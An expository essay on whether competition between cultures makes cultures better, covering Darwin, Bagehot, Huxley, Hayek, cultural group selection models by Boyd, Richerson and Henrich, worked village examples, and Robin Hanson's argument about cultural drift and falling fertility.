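# Does competition between cultures produce better cultures? The argument and the historical evidence

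## The claim, and three things "better" can mean

Scholars use the word culture for the beliefs, norms, skills and institutions that people acquire from one another, which differ between societies. Cultural evolution is the change in a population's culture over time, as people copy or keep some practices more than others. Since the nineteenth century, a number of writers have argued that rival groups have always competed and that those with better customs lasted, grew or found imitators, so that today's customs are on the whole better than the ones that disappeared. Other writers agree that some societies replaced others but deny that the replacements were improvements.

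The hopeful argument has three premises and a conclusion. Groups have different cultures. Each generation passes much of its culture on to the next, so the differences last. Some of these differences affect whether a group survives and spreads. Therefore the cultures that remain after a long period of competition are better than the ones that have gone. The premises are factual claims that historians and archaeologists can in principle check. Most of the disagreement is over the word "better" in the conclusion.

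### Learning from other people

Social learning is any learning that other people influence, such as hearing from a sister that nettles sting instead of finding out by touching one. Individual and social learning mix in practice, because even a farmer experimenting alone works with seeds, tools and fields that earlier farmers shaped. Manioc, a starchy root that can release poisonous hydrogen cyanide if unprocessed, shows how much can depend on social learning. Its bitter taste disappears during preparation before the root is safe to eat, and symptoms of poisoning appear long after the meal, so a cook relying only on taste and experience could serve poisonous manioc without realizing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) recounts that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich infers that no single person invented the processing method, and that improvements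 accumulated gradually across a population as people copied one another.

People are choosy about whom they copy. They learn from parents, other elders and peers, and they may favour prestigious individuals or whatever most people around them do, as Mesoudi explains in *Cultural Evolution* (2024). Copying successful people is a reasonable shortcut, since it is easier to see who is doing well than why, but people can pick up useless or harmful habits along with the useful ones. Following the majority keeps neighbouring groups distinct. Newcomers who do as the locals do leave the local custom unchanged, and an apprentice who copies one master badly can still end up close to the common practice by watching the others.

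Culture can change much faster than genes. People inherit genes only from their two parents, so a useful gene becomes common only as its carriers leave more surviving children than other people do, over many generations. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in *The Fatal Conceit* that people can pass on what they learn during their lives, whereas biologists exclude the inheritance of acquired bodily characteristics, and that a learner can draw on an indefinite number of cultural "ancestors". Learning from peers is especially quick, since a practice, whether useful or harmful, can spread through a population within one generation. Mesoudi illustrates the pace with powered flight, which went from the Wright brothers to the moon landing in 66 years. Two peoples with practically the same genes can therefore come to live very differently in a short time, and one may prosper where the other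 fails.

Some critics doubt that "evolution" is the right word for any of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin found nothing in culture that corresponds to biological reproduction, and preferred to explain each change from the particular history of the group. This objection probably doesn't defeat the argument, which needs customs to persist in recognisable form long enough to affect the group. Customs can do that without being copied exactly.

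In this argument, competition includes war, but a group can also outgrow its neighbours, attract migrants from them, or be copied by them. The spread of practices by any of these routes is called cultural group selection. Not every group's success is an example of it. A herd of fast deer leaves more young than a herd of slow ones, but this may simply be because faster deer do better in any herd. Similarly, a good digging stick can spread because each person who owns one eats better, without any rivalry between villages. Writers use group rivalry mainly to explain customs that harm the individuals who keep them but help the group as a whole.

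### Darwin on tribes, and Bagehot on nations

Charles Darwin faced this puzzle in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874). He reasoned that the bravest men, who always come to the front in war, would on average die in larger numbers than other men, so he thought it hardly probable that natural selection within a tribe could make such men more common. He suggested that other things might, such as the expectation of help in return and, more powerfully, the love of praise and the dread of blame. But he argued that a tribe with many members high in "patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage, and sympathy", always ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good, would defeat most other tribes. Since tribes have supplanted other tribes at all times, and morality is one important element in their success, Darwin concluded that the standard of morality will everywhere tend to rise.

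This is an early form of the whole chain, and its conclusion goes further than its premises. If morality is one of several elements in success, a tribe with worse morals and better weapons can win, and if that happened often enough the moral standard would fall. The virtues on Darwin's list also concern conduct towards fellow members, so a tribe could have all of them and be merciless to its neighbours. Darwin did not separate what people learn from what they inherit, since he thought that habits kept up over many generations probably become hereditary. He counted the colonial expansion of his own day as part of the same process, writing that "civilised" nations were everywhere supplanting "barbarous" ones, chiefly through their arts, meaning their technical skills. Yet directly after the passage on morality he admitted that it is very difficult to judge why one tribe rather than another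 has succeeded.

Darwin took the value of obedience from the English journalist Walter Bagehot, who had put the case for conflict more bluntly. In *The Use of Conflict* (1872), Bagehot wrote that the strongest nations tend to prevail over the others, and that "in certain marked peculiarities the strongest tend to be the best". He argued that early tribes won by holding together and that the most obedient held together best, so civilisation began because it was a military advantage. But he also asked how far the strongest nations are the best. War, he thought, trains people in valour, truthfulness, obedience and discipline, but does not foster humanity, charity or a sense of the rights of others. He traced the ancient world's indifference to pain, and early societies' contempt for women and the physically weak, to their habits of war. On balance he still thought that the warlike qualities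 tend mainly to good. A reviewer in The Spectator in January 1873 was less sure, because in prehistoric times a bad law that people feared more may have bound a society together better than a good law that they feared less.

### Adaptive, good to live under, morally good

Both men moved between senses of "better" that need separate names. In the evolutionary sense, a better custom is a more adaptive one, meaning that it does more to help a culture or its carriers persist and multiply. Calling a custom adaptive does not express approval of it, and whether it is adaptive depends on the place and time. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley wrote in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894) that if the hemisphere cooled again, the "fittest" plants might be only lichens and microscopic organisms, while in a hotter climate only tropical jungle creatures might flourish along the Thames.

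A custom can instead be better for its members, making them healthier, safer, better fed, freer or more content than they would be under the alternative. It may benefit only some of them, since slavery can enrich one part of a society at the expense of another. A custom can also be morally better, which depends on justice as well as comfort, and on how the group treats outsiders. Judging this requires a moral standard, which cannot be derived from counting the groups that survived.

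Suppose two villages of 300 people share a valley. In Overton girls must marry at sixteen, and the elders shame any couple with fewer than six children. In Netherby women marry in their late twenties, if they wish to, and have two or three. Overton grows by one per cent a year and Netherby does not grow at all, so after a century Overton has about 810 people to Netherby's 300. Overton's young men, short of land, then take over Netherby's fields. Early marriage is far more adaptive than Netherby's custom. But it makes life in Overton worse, at least for the women, who die in childbirth more often, and for the children, who are fed from smaller and smaller plots. Few readers will think it morally better to force girls into marriage. Netherby's customs may also be unjust, even if they are pleasant to live under, if the village keeps its plots large by turning away hungry strangers.

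Some customs are better in all three senses. A rule that keeps latrines away from the well reduces disease, lets the village grow and wrongs nobody. But showing that a custom is better in one sense does not show that it is better in the others.

The adaptive sense of "better" covers both the success of a culture and the success of the people who carry it, and one can occur without the other. An order of celibate monks can last for centuries by recruiting, although its members leave no children. *Cultural Evolution and its Discontents* goes much further, arguing that the systems of ideas that survive are the ones that, like parasites, are good at protecting and reproducing themselves, whether or not they benefit people.

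### The step from survival to merit

The claim that the surviving cultures are the best ones can be tested only with a measure of merit other than survival, such as how many children died, how long people had to work, or which way they moved when they were free to choose. If "best" just means "survived", the claim would be true whatever had happened, and Carthage would have counted as the better culture if it had beaten Rome.

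Even the claim that the winners were more adaptive needs evidence beyond their survival. A biologist can judge how well a moth matches the bark of a tree before counting the moths that birds have eaten. Likewise, a historian who calls a custom adaptive should be able to explain how it helped the group. Survival can also depend on luck, since a flood or an epidemic can destroy the village with the better customs.

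Huxley blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest" for much of the confusion, because "fittest" suggests "best" and "best" has a moral flavour. He argued that evolution may explain how good and evil tendencies arose but gives no new reason to prefer the good ones, since the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. He claimed that ethical progress means combating the struggle for existence, so that as many people as possible become fit to survive.

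Hayek, who thought that culture evolves largely through selection between groups, also denied that the traditions which win are necessarily good, any more than cockroaches have moral value for having lasted so long. He was answering the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had objected that if evolution were a guide to ethics, people ought not to care what course it took, since whatever came out would be the best. Hayek instead defended inherited traditions such as private property on factual grounds. He argued that the far-reaching order of trade that keeps so many people alive could not continue without them, and that discarding them would doom a large part of mankind to poverty and death. He was arguing from what is adaptive to what is good for people's lives, and he could be right or wrong about the facts. His argument leaves open whether people in a larger population living under such traditions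 live better, on average, than people in the smaller populations it displaced.

The main positions differ in which sense of "better" they defend. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson argue that competition between groups spread norms of cooperation. This is mainly a claim about what was adaptive, though cooperation often benefits members too. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Our Big Oops*, holds that such competition kept cultures adaptive until it weakened in modern times. He replies to people who care about other goals that lineages with maladaptive habits disappear, and can then achieve nothing. Andrew Bard Schmookler, by contrast, thinks that rivalry between societies selected for power, which is why civilisation's great transformations have not served human needs better. In the passage of his *The Parable of the Tribes* that OpEdNews reproduces, he compares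 power to a contaminant that gradually spreads to every society once it enters a system of competing societies.

These writers could disagree about several questions of fact. If groups seldom died out or gave up their customs, competition between them cannot have made cultures much better or worse. If competition did change cultures a lot, it matters whether the winners succeeded through trust and fair dealing among themselves or through numbers, weapons and disease. Evidence about the health, workload and freedom of foragers, people who live by hunting, gathering and fishing, helps show whether life improved when farmers replaced them. Useful knowledge that vanished with the losers counts against the hopeful view, unless the winners' knowledge more than made up for it. Hanson's worry about the present depends on whether one worldwide culture would be more fragile than the many it replaced.

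## The case that competition between groups built cooperative societies

The modern case for cultural group selection starts from the scale of human cooperation. The Turkana, cattle herders in northern Kenya, raid neighbouring peoples for livestock in parties that average 315 men. They have no chiefs who could order anyone to go. Most of the men in a party are not close kin, and many come from distant parts of Turkana country. The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that neighbours punish men who hang back. Other apes do nothing comparable. Richerson and Henrich (2012), in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions*, point out that chimpanzees react to the sight of an unknown chimpanzee with fear and aggression, whereas people treat most strangers as possible partners.

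Biologists explain most cooperation among animals by kinship or repeated interaction. An ant that helps her sisters helps copies of her own genes, and two animals that meet daily can each stop helping a partner that cheats. Neither explanation easily accounts for cooperation among 315 raiders. In a pair, withholding help punishes only the cheat, but in a large group it also hurts everybody who did their share. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that in models of repeated interaction, cooperation is not favoured in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

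Darwin's explanation, that tribes of brave and loyal men defeat the others, works only if tribes continue to differ in what their members inherit. Genetic differences between tribes mostly do not last. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, explain that migration evens out these differences unless it is very rare, and that selfish individuals tend to do better than generous ones within every group. They keep Darwin's idea of competition between tribes but argue that it acts mainly on culture.

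Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to history, calls his version of the theory cultural multilevel selection, because one trait can have opposite effects on individuals and on groups. In *For the Good of the Species*, he illustrates this with the Irish elk, an extinct deer. Each stag gained by having larger antlers than his rivals, but all the stags would have been better off with smaller ones. Turchin argues that selection on cultural traits took humans from small foraging bands to societies of millions in about 10,000 years.

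### What keeps neighbouring groups different

Groups can compete on their customs only while the customs differ, but people constantly marry into other groups, trade with them or flee to them, which can erode those differences. Suppose a village buries its dead, its neighbours burn theirs, and newcomers from the neighbouring villages replace a tenth of the village's adults each generation. If each child copies one adult at random, the share who bury their dead falls by a tenth each generation, to about 35 per cent after ten generations. If each child instead copies the majority of three adults, the share settles at about 93 per cent. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, calls this habit conformist transmission. It protects whichever custom is already common, so it would favour cremation just as strongly if the newcomers outnumbered the locals.

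Coordination has a similar effect. Many customs, such as driving on the left or holding the market on a Thursday, are useful only when other people share them, so a newcomer with a different habit has good reason to drop it. Neighbouring districts can therefore keep different customs for centuries, even when neither custom is better.

Punishment makes the differences sharper. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) describes villages in Nepal that share irrigation systems. If a farmer breaks the rules on water, the other villagers pen one of his cows in the middle of the village, where anyone may milk it, until he pays a fine. He loses money and milk, and his reputation suffers because everybody knows whose cow it is, while the neighbours who enforce the rule lose almost nothing.

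People use outward signs of group membership to choose whom to copy. Preschool children would rather learn from someone with their own accent, and one-year-olds tend to choose the foods that speakers of their own language choose. An immigrant with a foreign accent therefore has less influence on the next generation than an equally skilled native. Large institutions are also hard for other groups to copy. Richerson and Henrich observe that people inside one often know only their own part of it, so an outsider cannot learn how it works just by asking. The combined effect seems to be large, since Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated that neighbouring groups differ about ten times as much in culture as in genes.

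### Why a harmful norm can be as stable as a useful one

Punishment can keep almost any rule in place, because it works by hurting the rule-breaker, whether or not the rule does any good. Suppose every family in a district must slaughter an ox at a funeral, and neighbours refuse harvest help to any family that doesn't. Refusing help is little trouble for the neighbours, especially when hardly anyone breaks the rule, but a family without help could lose its crop. So every family slaughters the ox, even those that think the custom ruinous, and the district stays poor. Game theorists call this a stable equilibrium because no family can do better by changing alone, even if all would do better by changing together.

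Richerson and Henrich accept that reputation and punishment can stabilise behaviour that hurts both individuals and their group. They see it as a strength of the theory that the same mechanisms explain both cooperation and harmful customs. Some rules also last because they serve a powerful few. Currie and colleagues cite the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of Latin America, who set up institutions that sent wealth to Europe and hampered the region's economies long afterwards.

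*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* objects, however, that the model in which punishment can stabilise any behaviour makes the questionable assumption that people also punish those who cooperate but fail to punish others. If people punish only free riders, punishment favours cooperation directly, and competition between groups is less needed to explain it. The objection weakens that model, but Boyd and Karthik Panchanathan built another without the assumption. In theirs, neighbours stop helping anyone who breaks the rule, and no one has to force them to because withholding help saves them effort. Richerson and Henrich report that models of this type can also sustain any costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits anyone.

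Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had successive groups of ten students play a game in which each student could contribute to a common pool or hold back. Each group passed advice to the next, and later groups became better at punishing free riders together. This supports the idea that groups hand down the habit of punishing, though the experiment concerned only a rule that benefited the players. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, agrees that cultural groups compete, but thinks that people evaluate and redesign their rules instead of adopting them without question. If he is right, the families in the funeral district would eventually meet and agree to spare their oxen.

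Richerson and Henrich allow for such reforms but think them unreliable, because groups are bad at predicting the effects of new rules and their leaders often have interests of their own. Bad norms may also break down more often than good ones, since they provoke more resistance, but people often realise how bad their own norm is only when they know of a group that does better. Richerson and Henrich therefore put most weight on competition between groups. They add that groups which deliberately change their norms seem mostly to copy more successful groups, and they count this as cultural group selection too. That makes the theory broader but harder to refute, since a village decision that Smith would see as reasoned choice becomes evidence for group selection if someone at the meeting cited a neighbouring village's example.

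### Growth, imitation and migration in two villages

Cultural group selection can work through survival and growth, imitation or migration. Two imaginary villages of 500 people, Alder and Birch, show how these routes differ. Each has an irrigation channel that silts up every winter. Everyone in Alder helps clear it, but nobody in Birch does. The payoffs below are a villager's average gain, in sacks of grain, from dealing with each kind of neighbour. They follow a teaching model in the Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*.

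| | Neighbour clears | Neighbour does not clear |
|---|---|---|
| Villager clears | 3 | 0.5 |
| Villager does not clear | 2 | 1 |

In Alder a shirker gets 2 sacks instead of 3, and in Birch a lone volunteer gets 0.5 instead of 1. Each village therefore stays as it is, although people in Alder get three times as much. If a share *p* of a village clears the channel, a clearer gets 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) on average and a shirker gets 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The two amounts are equal when *p* is one third. Below that share clearers do worse than shirkers and give up, and above it clearing spreads until everyone does it.

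Suppose the payoffs affect only births and deaths, and a village grows by 4 per cent per generation for every sack. Alder then grows by 12 per cent a generation and Birch by 4 per cent. After ten generations, or about 250 years, Alder and the settlements its people have founded have 1,553 inhabitants and Birch has 740, so 68 per cent of the population clears its channels. After forty generations, or about 1,000 years, the figure is 95 per cent, without anyone changing their mind. If Alder had begun as the only such village among twenty of equal size, the norm would have taken those 1,000 years just to reach half the population.

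War is part of this route too, and Richerson and Henrich think military competition between whole societies also takes roughly a millennium to spread a norm. One of their cases is the Nuer of what is now South Sudan, who expanded at the expense of the Dinka. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly attributed the Nuer's demand for land to their ideas about brideprice, the cattle that a groom's family hands over, and their victories to a system of descent groups whose quarrelling branches united against outsiders. Conquest tends to spread a society's norms together, so the losers' useful customs do not easily mix with the winners' customs.

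Selective imitation means copying the practices of groups that appear to do well. Birch's villagers may notice Alder's harvests and start clearing their own channel, without anyone having to die or move. The Cultural Evolution Society's simulation uses the same payoffs. The good norm starts with 60 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another, and people usually copy those who are doing better. If one observation in a hundred is of somebody in the other group, the norm fails to catch on in the group where it is rare, but at two in a hundred it takes over. Boyd and Richerson found in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* that imitation can spread such norms quickly under plausible conditions and can combine good norms from different groups.

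British firms made the first synthetic dyes, but German firms built research laboratories and dominated the world market by 1900, and British and American firms later copied the laboratories on a large scale. Imitation works less well when outsiders cannot see what matters. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts a radio antenna, which neighbouring gangs of lobster fishers can see on a boat, with good bookkeeping, which they cannot. The bookkeeping might spread only because gangs without it fail. People can also copy the wrong thing. After the Second World War, some Pacific islanders built wooden control towers and held mock drills in the hope of becoming as rich as the American soldiers they had watched.

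Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether this kind of copying is group selection, since individuals seem to adopt the norm for their own advantage. Richerson and Henrich answer that people within a group behave much alike, so the differences in payoff that drive the copying are mostly between groups. The dispute is partly about what to call the process. For the question of whether cultures improved, it matters more that a norm can spread by imitation without anyone being destroyed.

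Selective migration means moving to a group that does better. In a laboratory experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, people moved from groups that could not punish free riders to groups that could. They earned more there and adopted the local norms. In the example, all 500 people of Birch could move to Alder without endangering its custom of clearing the channel, because half of the enlarged village would still follow it, well above the required third. Migration could also reform Birch if more than 250 people from Alder settled there and kept up the custom, because the original villagers would then find it worthwhile to join in.

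The custom survives immigration because individuals gain nothing by shirking in a village where most people work. Where individuals always gain by shirking, newcomers can ruin the group that attracted them. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* reports simulations in which free riders moved into a cooperative group because it was better off, and cooperation there disappeared when they never adopted its ways. Selective migration therefore depends on the conformity and punishment that keep groups different.

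People have no say when their group loses a war or is outgrown by a neighbour. Copying and moving involve decisions, but often only a few people make them. A king may impose a foreign custom on all his subjects, or a threatened people may copy an enemy's army simply to survive. Slaves cannot leave, and the Comanche turned captives or their children into Comanche within a generation or two. When ordinary people freely copy a norm or move to a group that has it, they presumably expect it to improve their lives. Their choice is some evidence that the norm is better for the people who live by it, whereas its spread through conquest or high birth rates is not.

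### Punishing gods and marriage rules

Henrich has applied the theory to religion. A large society depends on strangers dealing with each other when no neighbour is watching. If both parties believe that a god sees every act and punishes cheating, each has a reason to be honest and to expect honesty from fellow believers. Henrich and the psychologist Ara Norenzayan argue that groups with such beliefs could therefore cooperate in larger numbers, and that they expanded and won converts at the expense of other groups. They think demanding rituals help believers tell whom to trust, because people without real faith seldom perform them.

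Benjamin Purzycki, Henrich and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2016 with 591 people in eight communities, including some in Siberia, Tanzania and Fiji. Participants divided coins in private, under rules they could easily break in their own favour. Those who believed that their god knew more and punished more gave more coins to distant strangers of the same religion. This supports the claim that such beliefs affect behaviour, but it does not show that the beliefs came before the large societies they are supposed to have made possible.

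The main challenge to that order of events came in 2019, when Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of 414 societies in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They concluded that gods who punish wrongdoing usually appeared after a society had become large and complex, so belief in them could not have caused the growth. Bret Beheim, Henrich and others replied that the team had treated missing evidence about early beliefs as evidence that the beliefs were absent. Societies without writing leave little trace of what their gods cared about, and the result no longer held when the critics handled the gaps differently. Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. In a new analysis in 2022, Turchin and colleagues concluded that warfare had promoted both large societies and moralising religion, which would explain why the two so often occur together.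 The timing remains uncertain, and Henrich's account of religion is plausible but has weak historical support.

His argument about marriage concerns monogamy, a rule that rich men would be unlikely to choose for themselves. Most societies that anthropologists have recorded allowed a man several wives. In a village of 100 men and 100 women, if the ten richest men marry three women each, the other 90 men compete for 70 women and at least twenty stay single. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson argued in 2012 that unmarried men have little to lose and are more likely to turn to crime and violence, and that husbands who can hope for another wife invest less in their children. A society that limits even its richest men to one wife avoids some of this and so gains an advantage over its rivals. Richerson and Henrich limit the claim to certain social and economic conditions, and say that few people in monogamous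 societies understand these benefits or support the rule because of them.

In *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), Henrich made a related argument about the medieval Western Church, which forbade marriage even between distant cousins. He thinks the ban slowly broke up Europe's clans, and that people who could no longer rely on a clan joined with strangers in guilds, self-governing towns and universities. If he is right, Europe gained useful institutions from a rule the Church adopted for other reasons. That fits a theory in which customs arise for many reasons and competition determines which last, but it is not by itself evidence that the competition took place.

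### What the theorists mean by a good norm

Richerson and Henrich use "good norms" to mean norms that "led to success in inter-group competition". This is the adaptive sense of "better", which does not depend on how a group treats outsiders. If Alder had got its extra grain by robbing Birch, its share of the population would have risen at least as fast. The link between prosperity and growth was also an assumption of the example. Overton, which forced early marriages, outgrew its neighbour without any such link.

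The theory gives moral feeling a role. Richerson and Henrich think that competition between tribes, over a very long time, favoured people with a capacity for sympathy and loyalty, and that these feelings now influence which norms people support when they have a choice, which they often do not. In a slave-owning society, Richerson and Henrich write, sympathy might tempt many people to treat slaves as ordinary human beings, but law and custom prevent them from doing so except at the margin. Sympathy can change the institution only when the society is deciding on new rules. They also regard competition for members and customers among clubs, firms and states as far less destructive than war. This is a judgement about which kind of rivalry people should prefer, and the theory does not imply that the less destructive kind will prevail.

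Turkana loyalty extends to the whole people but not beyond it. Mathew and Boyd also asked Turkana warriors about imaginary raids. The men thought well of warriors who stole animals from another people and very badly of warriors who stole from another Turkana territory, although their own territory would have shared in the spoils either way.

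## Robin Hanson's case that weaker competition lets culture go wrong

If competition between groups built the norms that large societies depend on, those norms could decay once the competition weakens. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University best known for his work on prediction markets, has argued since 2024 that this is happening now. He accepts the account of cultural evolution that Boyd, Richerson and Henrich developed, and asks what it implies for a world whose societies are rich, mostly at peace and increasingly alike. He published the essay *Beware Cultural Drift* in April 2024 and has since written dozens of posts on the question on his blog, Overcoming Bias, which he indexes in *My Culture Posts*.

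Hanson came to the subject through birth rates. Standard models of economic growth imply that innovation stops if the population keeps shrinking, so he wanted to know why fertility was falling. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an undated interview with a podcaster named Ivan, he said he had found roughly half a dozen cultural trends behind the fall, including later parenthood and more intensive child-rearing. All of them pushed in the same direction, which made him suspect that something was wrong with how culture changes.

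### A cloud of cultures and a moving region

Hanson's argument depends on a distinction between what people can vary for themselves and what a whole society settles together. A baker can try a new kind of oven, and if it works other bakers will buy one. She can't so easily try a new rule about marriage or inheritance, because the law and other people's disapproval hold such rules fixed across the country. Hanson compares these shared norms to the features that all members of a species must have in common in order to breed. Such features improve mainly when some species flourish and others die out, and he thinks shared norms improve mainly when some societies flourish and others fail. His example of a norm that nearly every country shares is the ban on selling organs for transplant. He says only Iran allows such sales, so the world has little chance of learning whether the ban is wise.

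Hanson uses business firms as a small-scale model of cultures. He argues that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones, even though good ideas spread more easily inside a big firm. In a 2024 interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 235*), he added that firms' cultures usually decay, although their managers can dismiss almost anyone and could make a fortune by stopping the decay. He expects less of political leaders, who have less power over culture and less reason to use it. But the boundaries between firms are less clear than this model suggests. Ivan pointed out that a finance department may have more in common with other firms' finance departments than with its own firm's engineers.

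In Hanson's account of selection, each culture is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each way cultures can differ. Cultures inside an adaptive region of this space grow and split into new ones, while those outside it shrink and disappear. Hanson says selection must first keep cultures from getting worse, though people tend to think of it as making things better. Cultures can get worse because the adaptive region moves as technology and living conditions change, and because cultures themselves drift. Not every culture has to keep up, since the descendants of a few that do can replace the rest.

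Hanson says that whether the cloud of points can follow the region depends on four parameters: how many different cultures there are, how strong selection is (how much better a culture does inside the region than outside it), how fast the region moves, and how fast the cultures themselves change. He compares this to driving, where a car is more likely to leave the road if it is going fast, the road winds, and there is fog.

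Suppose conditions change and each culture has a one in twenty chance of already suiting the new ones. If cultures differ independently, the chance that at least one is suited is 99 per cent with a hundred cultures, 40 per cent with ten and 5 per cent with one. The suited culture must then spread before conditions change again. Alder's channel-clearing norm took 1,000 years to spread from a twentieth of the population to half by growth alone, which is fast enough if conditions change every thousand years but far too slow if they change every twenty.

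This picture leaves out imitation, which can work far faster than growth. Hanson allows that other countries might copy Iran if its organ market were a conspicuous success. But he thinks the people who now change culture are mostly guided by something other than long-run success, and he calls the result drift. A norm can change because the societies that hold it do better, or because people are following a programme that selection favoured long ago, much as animals behave differently in winter. Any other change is drift, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be adaptive, however popular it may be.

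Many people would defend modern reforms as adjustments to new circumstances, as when contraception weakened the case for old sexual prohibitions, or as the result of working out what a society's deeper values required all along. Hanson answers that selection tested only what people did, not the principles behind it, so when reformers derive a new practice from an old principle such as equality, nobody knows whether a society can last with it. He has little confidence either way about any single change, but guesses that a thousand of them together do harm. He is treating reform as something like random mutation, but people who abolish a rule have usually at least seen how it affected them.

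### The world in 1700 and the world today

Hanson thinks that all four parameters have moved from safe to dangerous values in three centuries.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred nations, and one elite culture across them |
| Selection | Famine, epidemics and war destroy cultures that go wrong | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates act over centuries |
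| Speed of environmental change | World economy doubles in about 1,000 years | World economy doubles in about 20 years |
| Internal change | People try to keep the old customs | Reformers and youth movements seek new ones |

Most people in 1700 lived in largely self-sufficient communities of about a thousand, close to the edge of survival. Empires took taxes and conscripts from them but cared little how they lived. A village that adopted a harmful marriage custom soon declined, and its neighbours absorbed it. From the nineteenth century, governments merged these communities into nations with a common language, common schools and a single market, often against local wishes. Over the past century, Hanson argues, the elites of those nations have also converged. Ambitious people he meets abroad assure him that they would fit into any international organisation. Food, dress and entertainment still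 vary, but he finds little variety left in deep culture, the norms, such as those on marriage, children and work, that affect survival and reproduction.

Hanson dates the taste for deliberate change to about 1900, when modernist artists, writers and politicians began to seek it. Secondary schools and colleges then brought young people together, and youth movements became one of the main ways reform happened. In his surveys, the young win at least three quarters of their cultural conflicts with the old.

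Some of these figures are guesses. Nobody has published a count of the cultures of 1700. "Hundreds of thousands" comes from dividing a world population of some 600 million into communities of a thousand, which treats each village as a separate culture, although neighbouring villages often shared a language, a religion and rules of marriage. When Ivan asked about an index of variety, Hanson said the hard part was deciding how much weight to give each dimension. He conceded that there might be ten deep cultures today instead of one, but he thinks the difference matters little beside the earlier number. The thousand-year doubling time is a rough estimate for economies that kept no national accounts. The modern figure is much firmer, though *Our Big Oops* slightly overstates the speed when it says "faster than every twenty years". Hanson's own calculation, in *How Much More Innovation Before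 Pause?* on Overcoming Bias, gives an average doubling time of 20 years since 1961 and 24 since 1980.

Hanson offers no comparable measure of selection. The contrast in selection may be weaker than it appears in the table, since plague and war could destroy well-run villages too.

### Fewer people and less innovation

Falling fertility is Hanson's main evidence that the shared culture has left the adaptive region. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) reports an analysis finding that humanity is probably below replacement, the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population steady, for the first time. The population will still grow for some decades because so many people are young. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde writes that low- and middle-income countries now account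 for most of the decline. He and Patrick Norrick attribute it to modernity, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. On that account, couples in many countries may be responding to similar costs without any drift in their values, though the population eventually shrinks either way.

Hanson's forecast of innovation assumes that the world makes new discoveries in proportion to the size of its economy. He supposes that the economy keeps growing for another 30 years, with doubling time *D*, and then shrinks for ever with halving time *H*. An economy that starts at size 1 and shrinks in this way produces a total of *H*/ln 2 over all future time. One that starts at the same size and keeps growing produces (*D*/ln 2)(2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) in *T* years. The two totals are equal when

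*T* = *D* log₂(1 + *H*/*D*).

The entire decline therefore yields only as much innovation as *T* years of ordinary growth. Hanson takes 23.9 years for *D* and 60 years for the halving time *H*, which corresponds to 1.48 children per woman. This makes *T* 43 years, and adding the 30 years before the peak gives a total of 73. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give totals of 58 and 92. He concludes that less than a century's worth of innovation remains. A later peak would extend this, and United Nations projections put the peak around 2080, about 25 years later than he does.

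Hanson draws on the economist Charles Jones, who studied models in which growth comes from people discovering ideas in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Jones found that under a falling population "living standards stagnate for a population that vanishes". Hanson sets out a simple version in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. Output is *Y* = *A*^*a* × *N*, where *A* is the level of technology and *N* the population, and technology improves at a rate proportional to *N*^*b* × *A*^*c*. More people find more ideas, and existing knowledge makes the next idea easier or harder to find depending on *c*. If *N* falls by a fixed percentage every year, the yearly additions to *A* dwindle. Unless *c* is greater than 1, they add up to a finite sum, so output per person, *A*^*a*, levels off.

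One of Hanson's readers objected that a smaller population would innovate more slowly but not stop. That is true, but the ceiling remains, because each new year's activity becomes a vanishing fraction of everything done before. Jones's result is milder than Hanson's forecast, because in the model the people who remain never become poorer. Hanson predicts a decline by adding effects that the model omits. A small market can't support large factories and complicated systems, and he thinks that societies became liberal largely to keep up with the most successful ones, so liberality would fade once innovation ended. Jones wrote that his results "are not a forecast", as Ivan notes in a follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*.

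Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who founded the theory Hanson relies on, do not share his alarm. In a 2024 interview, *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, Walker asked them whether falling fertility threatened advanced technology. Boyd answered that science and engineering now have their own institutions, which depend much less on population size than villagers' informal tinkering does. He also mentioned a model of Henrich's in which technology grows without limit above a certain population and vanishes below it. When Alex Mesoudi changed the model so that complicated skills take longer to learn, extra people brought diminishing returns. Boyd thought ten billion was a lot of people and said he would worry more at 100,000. Richerson added that formal education gives an engineer far more technical knowledge than anyone could get without it. Hanson replied that Boyd was mistaken, probably because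 he did not know the relevant economics.

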